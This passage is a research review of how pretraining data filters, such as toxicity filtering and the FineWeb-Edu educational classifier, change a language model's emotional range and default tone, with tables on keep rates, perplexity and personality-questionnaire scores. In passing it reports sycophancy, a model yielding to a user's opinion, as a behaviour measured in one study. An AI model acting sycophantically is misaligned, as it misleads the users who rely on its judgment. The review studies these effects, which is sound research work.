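Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found what looks like the opposite. They removed medical text from pretraining, then trained 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model pretrained with individual medical tokens filtered out refused held-out medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. A model pretrained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary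 questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford think this is compatible with the toxicity findings. A model that has never seen medical vocabulary can refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxic text mostly consists of familiar words arranged in hostile ways, so unfamiliarity doesn't help a model recognize it. Their filtered models also struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, which fits this explanation.

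Other researchers have reduced toxicity by suppressing toxic text instead of adding it. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes how to identify the training tokens most responsible for toxic output and reduce their influence during training. It reports up to ten times less toxicity than in untreated models and up to three times less than with methods such as DPO. These are best cases, but they show that a developer who only wants low toxicity has alternatives to training on 4chan text.

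### From toxicity to anger and despair

A model trained on little angry or despairing text would probably be calmer by default, just as the clean model was less toxic than the 4chan model. But when something provoked it, such as an abusive user or a long run of failures, its response would be harder for its developer to correct.

Correction would arguably be harder after filtering. Angry and despairing writing consists mostly of ordinary words, so on Rathi and Radford's reasoning emotion should behave like toxicity rather than medicine. A model trained on few examples of despair might give it nearly the same direction as tiredness or seriousness, and steering away from despair would then make the model glib about a bereavement. Filtering also makes a model somewhat worse at recognizing hostile text, and a model that misreads a user's anger is less able to answer it calmly. If a model has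 learned to write angrily, a developer could steer it away from rage by default and switch the steering off for a novelist who wants a furious monologue, but steering can't restore a way of writing that the model never learned.

The main objection is that anger and sadness are not rare, and even a severe filter could leave millions of angry passages in a web corpus. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that OLMo models consistently represented a kind of fact, such as which city is a country's capital, in a simple linear way once the paired terms had appeared together often enough in the training data. The threshold was about 1,000 times on average for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 4,000 for a 1-billion-parameter one. Emotions are not facts, so their thresholds may be quite different. The smaller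 model's higher threshold also suggests that a 1-billion-parameter experiment may exaggerate how much extra text a large model needs.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to emotion. It tests for directions that can steer four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at successive points in the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and those from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. The direction for evil reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour barely worked by the end of pretraining. The experiments steered towards these traits and didn't vary the corpus, so they are indirect evidence about keeping a model calm. Still, they suggest that a typical filter would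 leave a model with a usable direction for plain hostility. Filtering could more plausibly leave a model without one for subtler emotions, such as resignation or bitter amusement, or when the corpus excludes nearly all emotional writing.

4chan text would not be much use as a remedy either. /pol/ contains plenty of contempt and presumably very little grief, so adding it would make the base model more contemptuous. If Li and colleagues' method works because toxic text has a recognisable style, it may work less well for despair, which is scattered through novels, letters and support forums and has no single style.

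The method also depends on the later steering. If a developer releases the parameters, anyone can run the model without the steering and get the more toxic version. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which steering did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. The protection from filtering can also weaken. In the image-generation experiments in *No Safe Dose* (2026), filtering the pretraining data reduced unsafe output, but later fine-tuning on only safe images increased it again in every model. Adding angry text to make anger controllable is still riskier, because if the control fails, the model's output will be angrier than if the text had never been added.

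## Educational-quality classifiers and their preference for encyclopedic prose

Quality classifiers can remove much more text than toxicity filters. The strictest toxicity filters that Longpre and colleagues tried left about 60% of a corpus. FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face released in 2024, contains about 9% of its parent corpus, FineWeb (1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens). Its classifier selects pages that resemble material a schoolteacher could use.

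### How FineWeb-Edu grades a page

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) built FineWeb from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They first removed adult sites, pages not in English, duplicates and badly formatted text. Then they had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, grade the educational value of 460,000 randomly chosen pages on a scale from 0 to 5.

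The scoring prompt is additive. A page gets its first point for "some basic information relevant to educational topics" and its second for partly educational content, even if the writing is disorganised. The third is for coherent text that introduces ideas from school curricula and may resemble "an introductory section of a textbook". The fifth requires text "devoid of any non-educational or complex content". Penedo and colleagues set the target level at primary and middle school so that the scoring model wouldn't favour research abstracts.

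Grading all of FineWeb this way would have cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to imitate the grades. An existing embedding model turns each page x into a list of numbers e(x), and a linear regression, fitted to 410,000 of Llama's grades, turns that list into a score:

s(x) = w·e(x) + b

They rounded the score to a whole number and kept every page that scored at least 3. This cutoff gave the best compromise between performance on tests of knowledge and on other tests, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. On the 50,000 graded pages they had held back, the classifier achieved an F1 score of 82%, measured against Llama's grades rather than teachers'.

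The prompt has no rule against emotion, but it awards no points for it. A moving account of the slave trade could score well. A widow's diary, however well written, would reach 3 only if it also taught something on the curriculum.

Older quality classifiers selected text that resembled a reference set, rather than text with educational value. For GPT-3, the reference set consisted of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma, Reddit's measure of approval. RedPajama used a classifier for Wikipedia-level text, and CC-100 kept pages that a small model trained on Wikipedia could predict easily. A reference set that includes novels and popular Reddit links contains plenty of grief, jokes and indignation, so a classifier trained on it may let such writing through.

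### The same facts in an encyclopedic style

A filter that favours educational pages could be responding to what a page teaches or to how it sounds. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tried to separate the two. They had Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to keep every fact, add none and stay within 10% of the original length. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia. The last column of the table gives the pages that scored 2 or less before rewriting and passed a cutoff of 3 afterwards.

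| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the text gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and more than 7% for the Mixtral classifier. The abstract may have used the Mixtral figure by mistake. Either figure is large for a filter that keeps about 9% of its input. Scores from the FineWeb-Edu classifier also rose on average in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz checked.

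One example is a chatty review of a chocolate and rose tea. The reviewer calls it "one of the best cups of comfort" in a while, which the rewrite changes to "the user described it as one of the most comforting cups of tea". The rewrite raised the educational-quality score from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, so FineWeb-Edu would reject the original and accept the rewrite. Both versions mention the comfort, but the reviewer expresses it in the original, while a narrator reports it in the rewrite. Filtering this way shifts a corpus towards text that describes feelings rather than expressing them.

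The experiment doesn't show that the classifier penalises emotion, because the rewriting also changed the layout, the grammatical person and the order of the sentences, any of which could have raised the score. The prompt rewards coherence, so a tidier page deserves a somewhat higher grade anyway. Qwen didn't always follow its instructions either. It ended a rewritten classroom exercise on binary code with a sentence recommending it to educators, although that page's score was already high, at 4.17, and fell by 0.02 after the rewrite.

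Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had three people grade each of 100 pages with the FineWeb-Edu prompt. These scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, so some of the overscoring probably comes from the large model rather than the small classifier that imitates it. But the researchers picked the pages whose scores changed most under rewriting, so the gap could well be smaller on ordinary pages.

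### Which kinds of page get through

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a 200-billion-token web corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats (roughly, text types). They then used two classifiers to select the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens. One was FineWeb-Edu's, and the other came from DCLM, a project for comparing training data. The DCLM classifier scores text by how closely it resembles a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations.

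Each selection kept 15% of the corpus, so the keep rate for each text type can be calculated from its share before and after selection. The keep rates in the table use Wettig and colleagues' rounded shares.

| Text type | Share of corpus | Share after FineWeb-Edu | Keep rate | Share after DCLM | Keep rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 11% | 26.0% | 17% |
| Comments and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 8% | 12.4% | 22% |
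| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 10% | 5.4% | 43% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 2% | 1.2% | 9% |
| Essays, memoirs and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 31% | 11.0% | 25% |
| Encyclopedic and similar articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 63% | 6.9% | 29% |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept encyclopedic articles at about six times the rate of creative writing or personal blogs. The DCLM classifier kept creative writing at a higher rate than encyclopedic articles, perhaps because people ask GPT-4 for stories. Two quality filters can therefore shift the emotional mix of a corpus in different directions.

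Even FineWeb-Edu's classifier doesn't select uniformly against emotional writing. The nonfiction category's share doubled. It includes memoirs and obituaries, but also editorials and magazine profiles, and nobody counted these separately. The changes in topic were also mixed. Pages about family, friends and relationships fell from 4.8% of the corpus to 1.3%, and entertainment fell from 8.1% to 1.6%. Religion rose from 4.8% to 8.1% and health from 6.5% to 14.3%, and both subjects give people reasons to write about fear and consolation. Health pages that pass the filter probably explain illnesses more often than they describe living with them, though the topic labels can't confirm this.

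The real FineWeb-Edu applies a fixed cutoff to a different corpus and keeps a smaller fraction of it than this simulation does, so most of its keep rates are probably lower. Penedo and colleagues noticed a related change in the words that accompany religious terms. In FineWeb these associations often involved intimacy, as in "christian dating", but less so in FineWeb-Edu. Much of what disappeared there must have been advertising for dating sites.

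In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) applied a different quality classifier to more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots. Science, health and law had large proportions of high-quality pages, while pages from online communities were mostly low quality. "Sensitive subjects" such as war and protest had the third-highest proportion of high-quality pages, and most pages on these subjects were news articles. Painful events may therefore remain in a filtered corpus, but mainly as journalists describe them.

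### Older filters and the personal web

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found in *AboutMe* that not all quality filters penalize personal writing. They collected 10.3 million websites on which the creators describe themselves, took one other page from each site, and ran ten filters on these pages. Six of the filters measured quality and four identified English. All ten predate FineWeb-Edu.

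One of the six was a set of rules, first written for the language model Gopher, that check a page's length, repetition, symbols and use of common English words. Clusters of words on the self-description pages defined the topics. The Gopher rules removed 19% of pages in a cluster marked by "blog" and "like", among the lowest rates for any topic, and 47% of pages in one about women's fashion. Among people who stated an occupation or role, counsellors lost 16% of their pages and psychotherapists 17%, also among the lowest rates. Such rules remove lists of products more often than connected sentences. A therapist's page may be a price list or an advertisement for couples' counselling, so a low removal rate for therapists doesn't prove that emotional writing survived.

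When Lucy and colleagues simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, three of the classifiers trained on reference sets removed between 16% and 21% of the pages in the blog cluster. A classifier trained on Wikipedia alone removed 20% of the pages by people who called themselves "momma" and 19% of those by people who called themselves "mama", while it gave high scores to pages by sopranos and composers. But the classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit favoured a cluster marked by the words "like" and "love". Keeping only the top-scoring 10% of pages retained 18% of that cluster.

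The reference text only partly determines which pages a filter favours. Another quality filter also used Wikipedia, but scored each page by how well a small language model predicted it. Its average scores across the 50 topics correlated at only 0.38 with those of the Wikipedia classifier. In all ten filters, pages by individuals survived more often than pages by organisations, so older filters did not remove writing simply for being personal.

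FineWeb-Edu was selected from FineWeb, which had already been filtered with the Gopher rules. Blogs tend to pass those rules, but their share falls when the educational classifier selects from the remaining text. A developer who stopped at FineWeb would have a corpus with a much more personal voice.

### Exam scores and the prediction of informal text

Developers accept these losses because the filter raises exam scores. Penedo and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. Training on FineWeb-Edu raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Wettig and colleagues found a similar benefit in 1.4-billion-parameter models, whose average score on nine tests rose from 51.6 to 54.2.

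Among the nine tests, scores fell on two that involve everyday life. HellaSwag dropped from 57.5 to 56.0, and Social IQa, which tests common sense about social situations, dropped from 49.9 to 47.9. Social IQa comes closest of the nine to testing emotion recognition, so its drop is relevant here, but it is small. Across Wettig and colleagues' other data mixtures, the Social IQa score ranged from 47.4 to 50.7 with no obvious pattern, and the difference might disappear in a second training run.

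The losses show up more clearly in how well a model predicts informal text. Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity (lower is better).

| Test text | Model trained on FineWeb | Model trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in White-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

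On Reddit text, the FineWeb-Edu model gave each token about 80% of the probability that the FineWeb model gave it, in the geometric mean. The figure was 51% for the White-aligned tweets and lower for tweets in the other dialect, a gap that many other filters also produce. People argue, complain and console each other on Reddit and Twitter, so a model that predicts such text badly has probably lost some of the emotional range it could reach. It is unclear how much of the drop is due to emotional content, since tweets also contain slang, hashtags and odd spellings. Books are also full of emotion but became only slightly harder to predict, which suggests that the model lost less of its literary range than of its conversational range.

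Wettig and colleagues copied the mix of topics and text types that FineWeb-Edu's classifier produces, but filled each category with random pages instead of high-scoring ones. The copied mix gave 84% of the classifier's average gain on the nine tests. It raised perplexity on ordinary web text from 12.1 to 12.9, while the classifier's own selection raised it to 14.7. On a logarithmic scale, the first increase is about a third of the second.

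So most of the benefit came from choosing the right kinds of page, while choosing among pages of the same kind caused most of the harm to general prediction. The blogs that survive the classifier are presumably the ones that read most like lessons. A developer who wants the exam scores without losing so much ordinary writing could instead set quotas for each kind of page and fill them at random. There would still be fewer blogs, but those that remained would be as varied as blogs in general.

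Combining quotas with a quality classifier gave the highest average of all, 56.2. The difficulty is deciding what the quotas should optimize. Wettig and colleagues tuned theirs for scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, with no separate goal of preserving other kinds of writing. The resulting mixture cut creative writing from 1.9% to 0.3% and user reviews to almost nothing.

### When the unfiltered text wins

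Whether filtering helps also depends on model size and training length. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, drew a random pool of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept about half of the pool, and the full DCLM pipeline kept 2%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the data as often as it helped, and measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic text.

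At 15 million parameters, a model trained on the unfiltered pool seemed unlikely ever to catch up with models trained on four of the five filtered versions. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered pool overtook those trained on any of the five after enough training. FineWeb-Edu was used as a test set, not as one of the filters. The trend held for each test set separately, so the larger models trained on unfiltered data eventually became better even at predicting educational pages.

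Part of the explanation is that filtering throws data away. Two percent of 670 million tokens is about 13 million, and a model that goes through such a small corpus again and again has little left to learn from it. Mohri and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model in which several kinds of text compete for limited capacity. With capacity r, the lowest achievable error is

error = σ²(r+1) + σ²(r+2) + … + noise

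where each σ measures the contribution of one independent pattern, from the largest to the smallest. A model with too little capacity has to give up the smallest patterns, while a big enough one can learn them all. Rare patterns contribute less, other things being equal. If this carries over to real models, a small model trained on everything might still handle unusual emotional writing badly, but a large one could learn from quarrels and condolences without forgetting any chemistry.

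Developers today still have reason to filter. Larger pools needed disproportionately more training before the unfiltered text outperformed the filtered text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would overtake one common filtered version at about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. They also measured only loss and standard benchmarks. A model trained on the unfiltered web might have a wider emotional range, but spam and abuse would presumably affect its default tone too.

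### How to measure the emotion that filters remove

None of these researchers measured the emotional content of the pages that a quality filter keeps and discards. Most of the tools needed are public, including the FineWeb-Edu classifier and Wettig and colleagues' labels for topic and format. A researcher could sample 100,000 FineWeb pages, split them into passages, label the emotion in each passage, and compare how often the filter keeps pages containing each emotion. If 1% of the pages contained anger, the sample would include 1,000 of them, enough to distinguish a keep rate of 9% from one of 6%.

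The harder part is finding out why an emotion becomes rarer. Its overall keep rate depends on where people express it and on what the filter does there:

K(e) = Σ P(t|e) · k(t,e)

Here P(t|e) is the share of emotion e that occurs in text type t, and k(t,e) is the keep rate for that emotion within that type. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of grief occurs in blogs, 20% in comments and 20% in memoirs and essays, and that the filter ignores emotion within each type. With the keep rates from the *Organize the Web* simulation, about 14% of the grief would survive, close to the 15% of text kept overall. If 60% of delight occurs in blogs and 40% in user reviews, about 7% of it would survive. A filter that ignores emotion could therefore halve delight's share of the corpus while barely changing grief's.

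Comparing emotional and neutral passages of the same type and topic would show whether the filter does more than this. The labels would have to distinguish emotions a writer expresses from those the writer only describes. Otherwise, the two versions of the tea review would count as equal. Automatic emotion classifiers may not be able to make that distinction, so people would need to label a few thousand passages from both sides of the cutoff.

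A variation on the rewriting test could check whether anger directly affects the score. The rewriter would produce a calm and an angry first-person version of each page, rather than a Wikipedia-style one, and keep the facts, length and tidiness of the paragraphs the same. If the angry versions scored lower, the classifier would be responding to the expression of anger itself, and a quota for blogs would not be enough to protect angry writing.

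## Models trained on one kind of text

A quality classifier changes the mix of text types in a corpus, but it also changes many other things. Two experiments come closer to isolating the effect of text type by training separate models on different kinds of text. One measured the models' capabilities, and the other gave them a personality questionnaire, which is closer to emotion but much harder to interpret.

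### One model for each text type

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to sort a large English web corpus by text type, which linguists call "register". They trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each of 12 types, for up to 100 billion tokens. Nine were broad types, such as opinion (reviews, opinion blogs and sermons) and narrative (news and blogs). Two were subtypes, and one was a hybrid of pages that the classifier labelled as both instructions and information. They also trained a model on a random sample of the whole corpus.

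The table gives average scores on nine multiple-choice tests for most of these models. Guessing would score about 31%.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Hybrid of instructions and information | 46.5% |
| Full mix | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| Instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2% |
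| News only | 41.8% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The model trained on the full mix outperformed every model trained on a single type of text, and only the hybrid outperformed the full mix. Opinion came fourth, counting the full mix, and was less than 0.01 percentage points ahead of instructions. That gap is too small to be meaningful with only one model per type.

The mixtures that Myntti and colleagues tried next provide better evidence for the value of opinion. A model trained on equal parts of instructions, descriptions and the hybrid scored 46.6%, the same as one trained on FineWeb. Adding an equal part of opinion raised the score to 47.5%, the highest in the study. Adding narrative as well lowered it to 47.2%, and adding forum discussions lowered it to 46.4%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier rejects nearly all user reviews, so it may be discarding text that would improve even exam scores.

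The model trained on narrative did well on the social questions in Social IQa, but this is weak evidence that stories teach a model how people feel and react. Scores on this test barely moved during training. The largest rise was about three percentage points, and the hybrid of instructions and information produced about as much gain as narrative did. News seems to make up most of the narrative text, yet the narrative model scored more than two points higher on average than the model trained only on news. The blogs and stories in the remainder may contribute more than their share of the text suggests.

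### What the tests leave out

The lyrics model scored less than five points above guessing. The corpus contained only 20 billion tokens of lyrics and poems, so the model went through them about five times. It did badly even before the repetition began, which Myntti and colleagues attribute to the nature of the text and the choice of tests. They point out that none of the tests measures poetic ability. The tests also don't measure how well a model can console a widow or write a frightening threat. This includes Social IQa, which is about people but only requires the model to pick an answer.

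A developer who chose training text by these averages would pick the winning mixture, which has equal parts of instructions, descriptions, the hybrid and opinion. It raises the average score from 45.7% to 47.5%, but includes lyrics, forum arguments and interviews only where the classifier gave a page more than one label or made a mistake. The developer could not tell from the averages whether the model had become worse at writing a lament or a quarrel. The model would still learn some emotional writing from the opinion pages, but much of it would be the enthusiasm and indignation of reviewers, columnists and preachers.

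Researchers could easily check for this loss by measuring how well each model predicts unseen text of every type, then comparing the models trained on the winning mixture and the full mix on lyrics and forum posts. If both models predicted lyrics equally well, there would be little reason to worry.

### Eleven versions of Llama

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, continued pretraining a finished base model, Llama-3-8B, on parts of the Pile. They had GPT-5 suggest combinations of sources to suit various characters, such as a "Health Advisor" trained on medical papers and Wikipedia. This gave 11 variants. Each was trained on about 68.6 million tokens, the size of the smallest source, which is less than a thousandth of the amount used for each of Myntti and colleagues' models.

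Wang and colleagues then gave every model the Machine Personality Inventory, which measures the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Jiang, Xu and colleagues adapted the inventory from questionnaires for people. Neuroticism, a tendency to be anxious, tense and unstable, is the trait most relevant to emotion. Wang and colleagues used the longer version, which has about 1,000 statements, such as one about doing things "you later regret". For each statement, the model chooses one of five options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate", scored from 5 down to 1. Statements that count against a trait are scored in reverse, and the trait score is the average. On a shorter version, people average 2.80 for neuroticism, 3.41 for extraversion and 3.66 for agreeableness.

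Wang and colleagues hypothesized that text with frequent swings between positive and negative sentiment would make a model more neurotic. They scored the sentiment of every sentence in a 200,000-token sample of each variant's training text and calculated the standard deviation of the scores. The table lists the variants from most to least varied sentiment.

| Variant | Further training text | Variation of sentiment | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
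|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B | None | n/a | 3.14 | 3.33 | 3.07 |
| Literary Classicist | Classic books | 0.244 | 2.75 | 3.16 | 3.03 |
| Technical Communicator | Technical Q&A, code | 0.233 | 2.82 | 2.91 | 2.88 |
| Business Advisor | Company emails, technical Q&A, tech news forum | 0.214 | 2.99 | 3.10 | 3.08 |
| Inventive Technologist | Tech news forum, code | 0.185 | 2.87 | 2.91 | 3.11 |
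| Cultural Scholar | Classic books, Wikipedia | 0.184 | 3.06 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Scientific Mathematician | Science preprints, mathematics | 0.176 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 3.14 |
| Health Advisor | Medical papers, Wikipedia | 0.170 | 3.15 | 3.16 | 3.02 |
| Scientific Scholar | Science preprints, philosophy, grant abstracts | 0.168 | 2.82 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Biomedical Expert | Grant abstracts, medical papers | 0.166 | 3.03 | 3.13 | 3.05 |
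| Patent Strategist | Philosophy, court documents | 0.154 | 2.84 | 3.02 | 3.01 |
| Legal Analyst | Court documents | 0.150 | 2.85 | 2.96 | 2.86 |

The table doesn't support their idea. The classic books had the most varied sentiment but produced the least neurotic variant, while the most neurotic variant was trained on medical papers and Wikipedia. Across the 11 variants, the correlation between variation in sentiment and neuroticism is −0.32, which has the opposite sign from what their idea predicts. But with so few models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.60 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the figures don't show that varied sentiment makes a model calmer either.

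The paper's main example of a cause, that commands in the training text produce extraversion, is no better supported, since the correlation between the two is also about −0.32. The mathematical text had by far the highest rate of commands, at 12.1% of sentences, but the variant trained on it scored only 2.99 for extraversion. Wang and colleagues suggest that the "we" of mathematical writing made the model cooperative instead. The Technical Communicator's text was also full of personal pronouns, yet that variant scored low on agreeableness, which they attribute to the frustration in technical forums. With five measurements of each corpus and 11 variants, researchers could find an explanation of this kind for almost any score.

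The design couldn't establish sentiment as a cause, because classic books also differ from court documents in subject, vocabulary, age and sentence length. The variants also share sources (classic books went into two of them, for example), so they amount to fewer than 11 independent cases. To test whether sentiment is a cause, a researcher would have to change a text's sentiment and keep everything else the same.

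### The "suppression advantage"

Wang and colleagues also report a "suppression advantage", meaning that models with weaker social traits reason better. Their main example is the Technical Communicator, which is low in extraversion and agreeableness. If this advantage were real, a developer could have a practical reason to want an emotionally flat model.

But the original Llama-3-8B was the most extraverted of the 12 models, and it beat the Technical Communicator in all seven subject groups of MMLU-Pro, the harder of the study's two exams. The original's unweighted average over the groups was 39.4%, and the Technical Communicator's was 37.2%. The Literary Classicist, which tied for the most extraverted variant, averaged 37.3%. It led the variants in social science, law and psychology, while the Technical Communicator led them in health and in a miscellaneous group.

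Wang and colleagues' own correlations also point the other way. On MMLU-Pro, extraversion correlated with scores in science and mathematics (0.43) and in social science (0.48). They explain the conflict by proposing two kinds of successful model, the expressive generalist and the suppressed specialist, with weaker models in between. This fits their plotted data, but they formed the idea after seeing the results. Five traits and 14 sets of exam scores allow 70 correlations, of which three or four would look significant by chance, and none of the correlations they highlight would pass the significance test.

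The exam scores may have another explanation. Training a finished model further on a narrow set of texts can erase some of what it learned earlier, and some texts do more damage than others. The original model had the highest score in six of the seven MMLU-Pro groups, so what Wang and colleagues call an advantage may only mean that technical questions and code did less harm than most of the other sources.

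### Giving a questionnaire to a base model

A more basic problem is that a base model only continues text, so there is no particular reason to expect it to treat a statement beginning with "you" as being about itself, or to give an answer that reflects how it writes.

A model that chose among the five options at random would average 3, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The original Llama-3-8B had averages between 3.07 and 3.33 and standard deviations between 1.32 and 1.44, so its answers look close to random. If each trait has about 200 questions, random answering would also make trait scores vary between models, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Among the 11 variants, the standard deviations were 0.10 for extraversion, 0.09 for agreeableness and 0.12 for neuroticism. Most of the apparent differences in personality could therefore be noise.

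A preference for particular answers can do more harm than randomness. Let p be the share of a trait's questions on which agreement raises the score, and let m be the model's average answer before any reversal, from 1 for "very inaccurate" to 5 for "very accurate". If the model's answers don't depend on the questions, then

trait score = 3 + (2p − 1)(m − 3)

A model's bias towards answering "accurate" cancels out only when exactly half of the questions are reversed. Otherwise, the wording of the questionnaire affects the model's personality scores.

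This seems to have happened to BART, an older model without post-training that Jiang and colleagues tested on 120 questions. Its scores of 3.83 for neuroticism, 4.00 for extraversion and 2.17 for agreeableness would normally describe an anxious, disagreeable extravert. The standard deviations for all five traits were as large as the averages allow, however, so BART must have given only the two most extreme answers. The simplest explanation is that it gave the same one every time. If so, its neuroticism score reflects only that about 71% of the neuroticism questions are scored in the same direction.

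Jiang and colleagues consider a personality trait clear only if the model's score is well away from 3 and its answers are consistent. They found that models without post-training lacked stable personalities. None of Wang and colleagues' variants convincingly meets these criteria for neuroticism. The lowest score is 2.75, with a standard deviation of 1.15.

Further training changed how some variants answered. The Legal Analyst's standard deviations fell to between 1.07 and 1.13 while its averages stayed near 3, so it chose moderate answers more often than the original model. This may be a habit with multiple-choice questions rather than a calmer temperament.

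Other researchers have found the same weakness in surveys of language models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave US census questions to 43 models, including base versions of Llama 3. The models strongly favoured or avoided the option labelled "A". When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers became almost uniform, whatever their size or training data. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) reports that models chose the same answers on a personality test even when the statement was removed. *Alignment Pretraining* also scored its base models on a multiple-choice personality test by taking the most probable letter, so those scores need the same caution.

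There is some evidence that some models do respond to what a questionnaire's questions mean. *MindShift* (2025) tested Qwen-2 and LLaMA-3 models with the MMPI, a clinical questionnaire with built-in checks for careless answering. For most models, answers to related questions agreed about as well as they do in people, and the checks flagged the models with unreliable answers. But a model can consistently describe a character it would never adopt in its ordinary prose.

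A base model may need some text to continue from. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) describes prompts that begin with questions a person has already answered. The model then predicts that person's next answer. Large models reached accuracies of up to 95% on some questions, but Llama 3.1 8B, the same size as Wang and colleagues' model, didn't consistently beat a rule of always giving the most common answer. Even when the method works, it measures how well a model can imitate a respondent, which is closer to the range of tones it can reach than to its default tone.

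### Self-reports and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, repeating each question 27 times under different prompts and settings. Answers to the Big Five questions varied 40% less after post-training, so the questionnaire might at least work for finished assistants. The post-trained models also scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism.

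In people, higher neuroticism goes with weaker self-control. The post-trained models showed this pattern strongly, but the base models showed no reliable link between the two traits. A base model's neuroticism score may therefore not measure what psychologists mean by the term.

Han and colleagues then tested whether self-reports predicted behaviour in 12 post-trained models. The tasks covered risk-taking in a card game, social bias, two kinds of honesty, and sycophancy, which is the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. Neuroticism had the lowest share of any trait, with 45% of all its links running in the expected direction. One very large model, with 235 billion parameters, did clearly better than chance.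 When the researchers told models to be agreeable, the self-reports changed a lot, but sycophancy changed little or inconsistently.

None of these tasks measured emotional writing. A model's description of itself could predict its tone better than its choices in a card game, since self-description and tone are both matters of wording. Han and colleagues also left base models out of the behavioural tests because their answers were less stable. Their results therefore don't prove that a base model's questionnaire score is useless for predicting its tone, but they do mean that anyone who uses the score that way needs to show that it works.

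Given these problems, very little of the argument in *Experiences Build Characters* holds up. Further training on different texts changed how Llama-3-8B answered a questionnaire and how far its exam scores fell. It is plausible that the training also changed the model's emotional tone, but the experiment included no analysis of text the models wrote.

### Reading what a model writes

In *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) compared text from GPT-2 with a held-out sample of WebText, the web corpus used to train it. They used a classifier to score both for the Big Five personality traits, with emotional stability in place of its opposite, neuroticism. They then measured the distance between the two distributions of scores, where 0 means that they are identical.

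| Trait | GPT-2 with no prompt | GPT-2 continuing questionnaire statements |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.032 | 0.154 |
| Extraversion | 0.048 | 0.630 |
| Agreeableness | 0.102 | 0.205 |

Without a prompt, GPT-2's text had almost the same distribution of traits as the corpus. When it continued statements from a questionnaire, the two distributions differed more, especially for extraversion. Karra and colleagues prefer the questionnaire because unprompted text is mostly factual and may hide the model's inherent traits. For emotional register, unprompted text should be preferred because it shows the model's default tone, which is neutral if most of that text is neutral.

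The close match is partly what one would expect from pretraining. It may also look closer than it is, because a classifier that gives factual sentences middling scores will score any two factual collections similarly. The result also comes from a single, old model, GPT-2. Still, it suggests that a corpus's emotional mix is a good first guess at the default tone of a base model trained on it.

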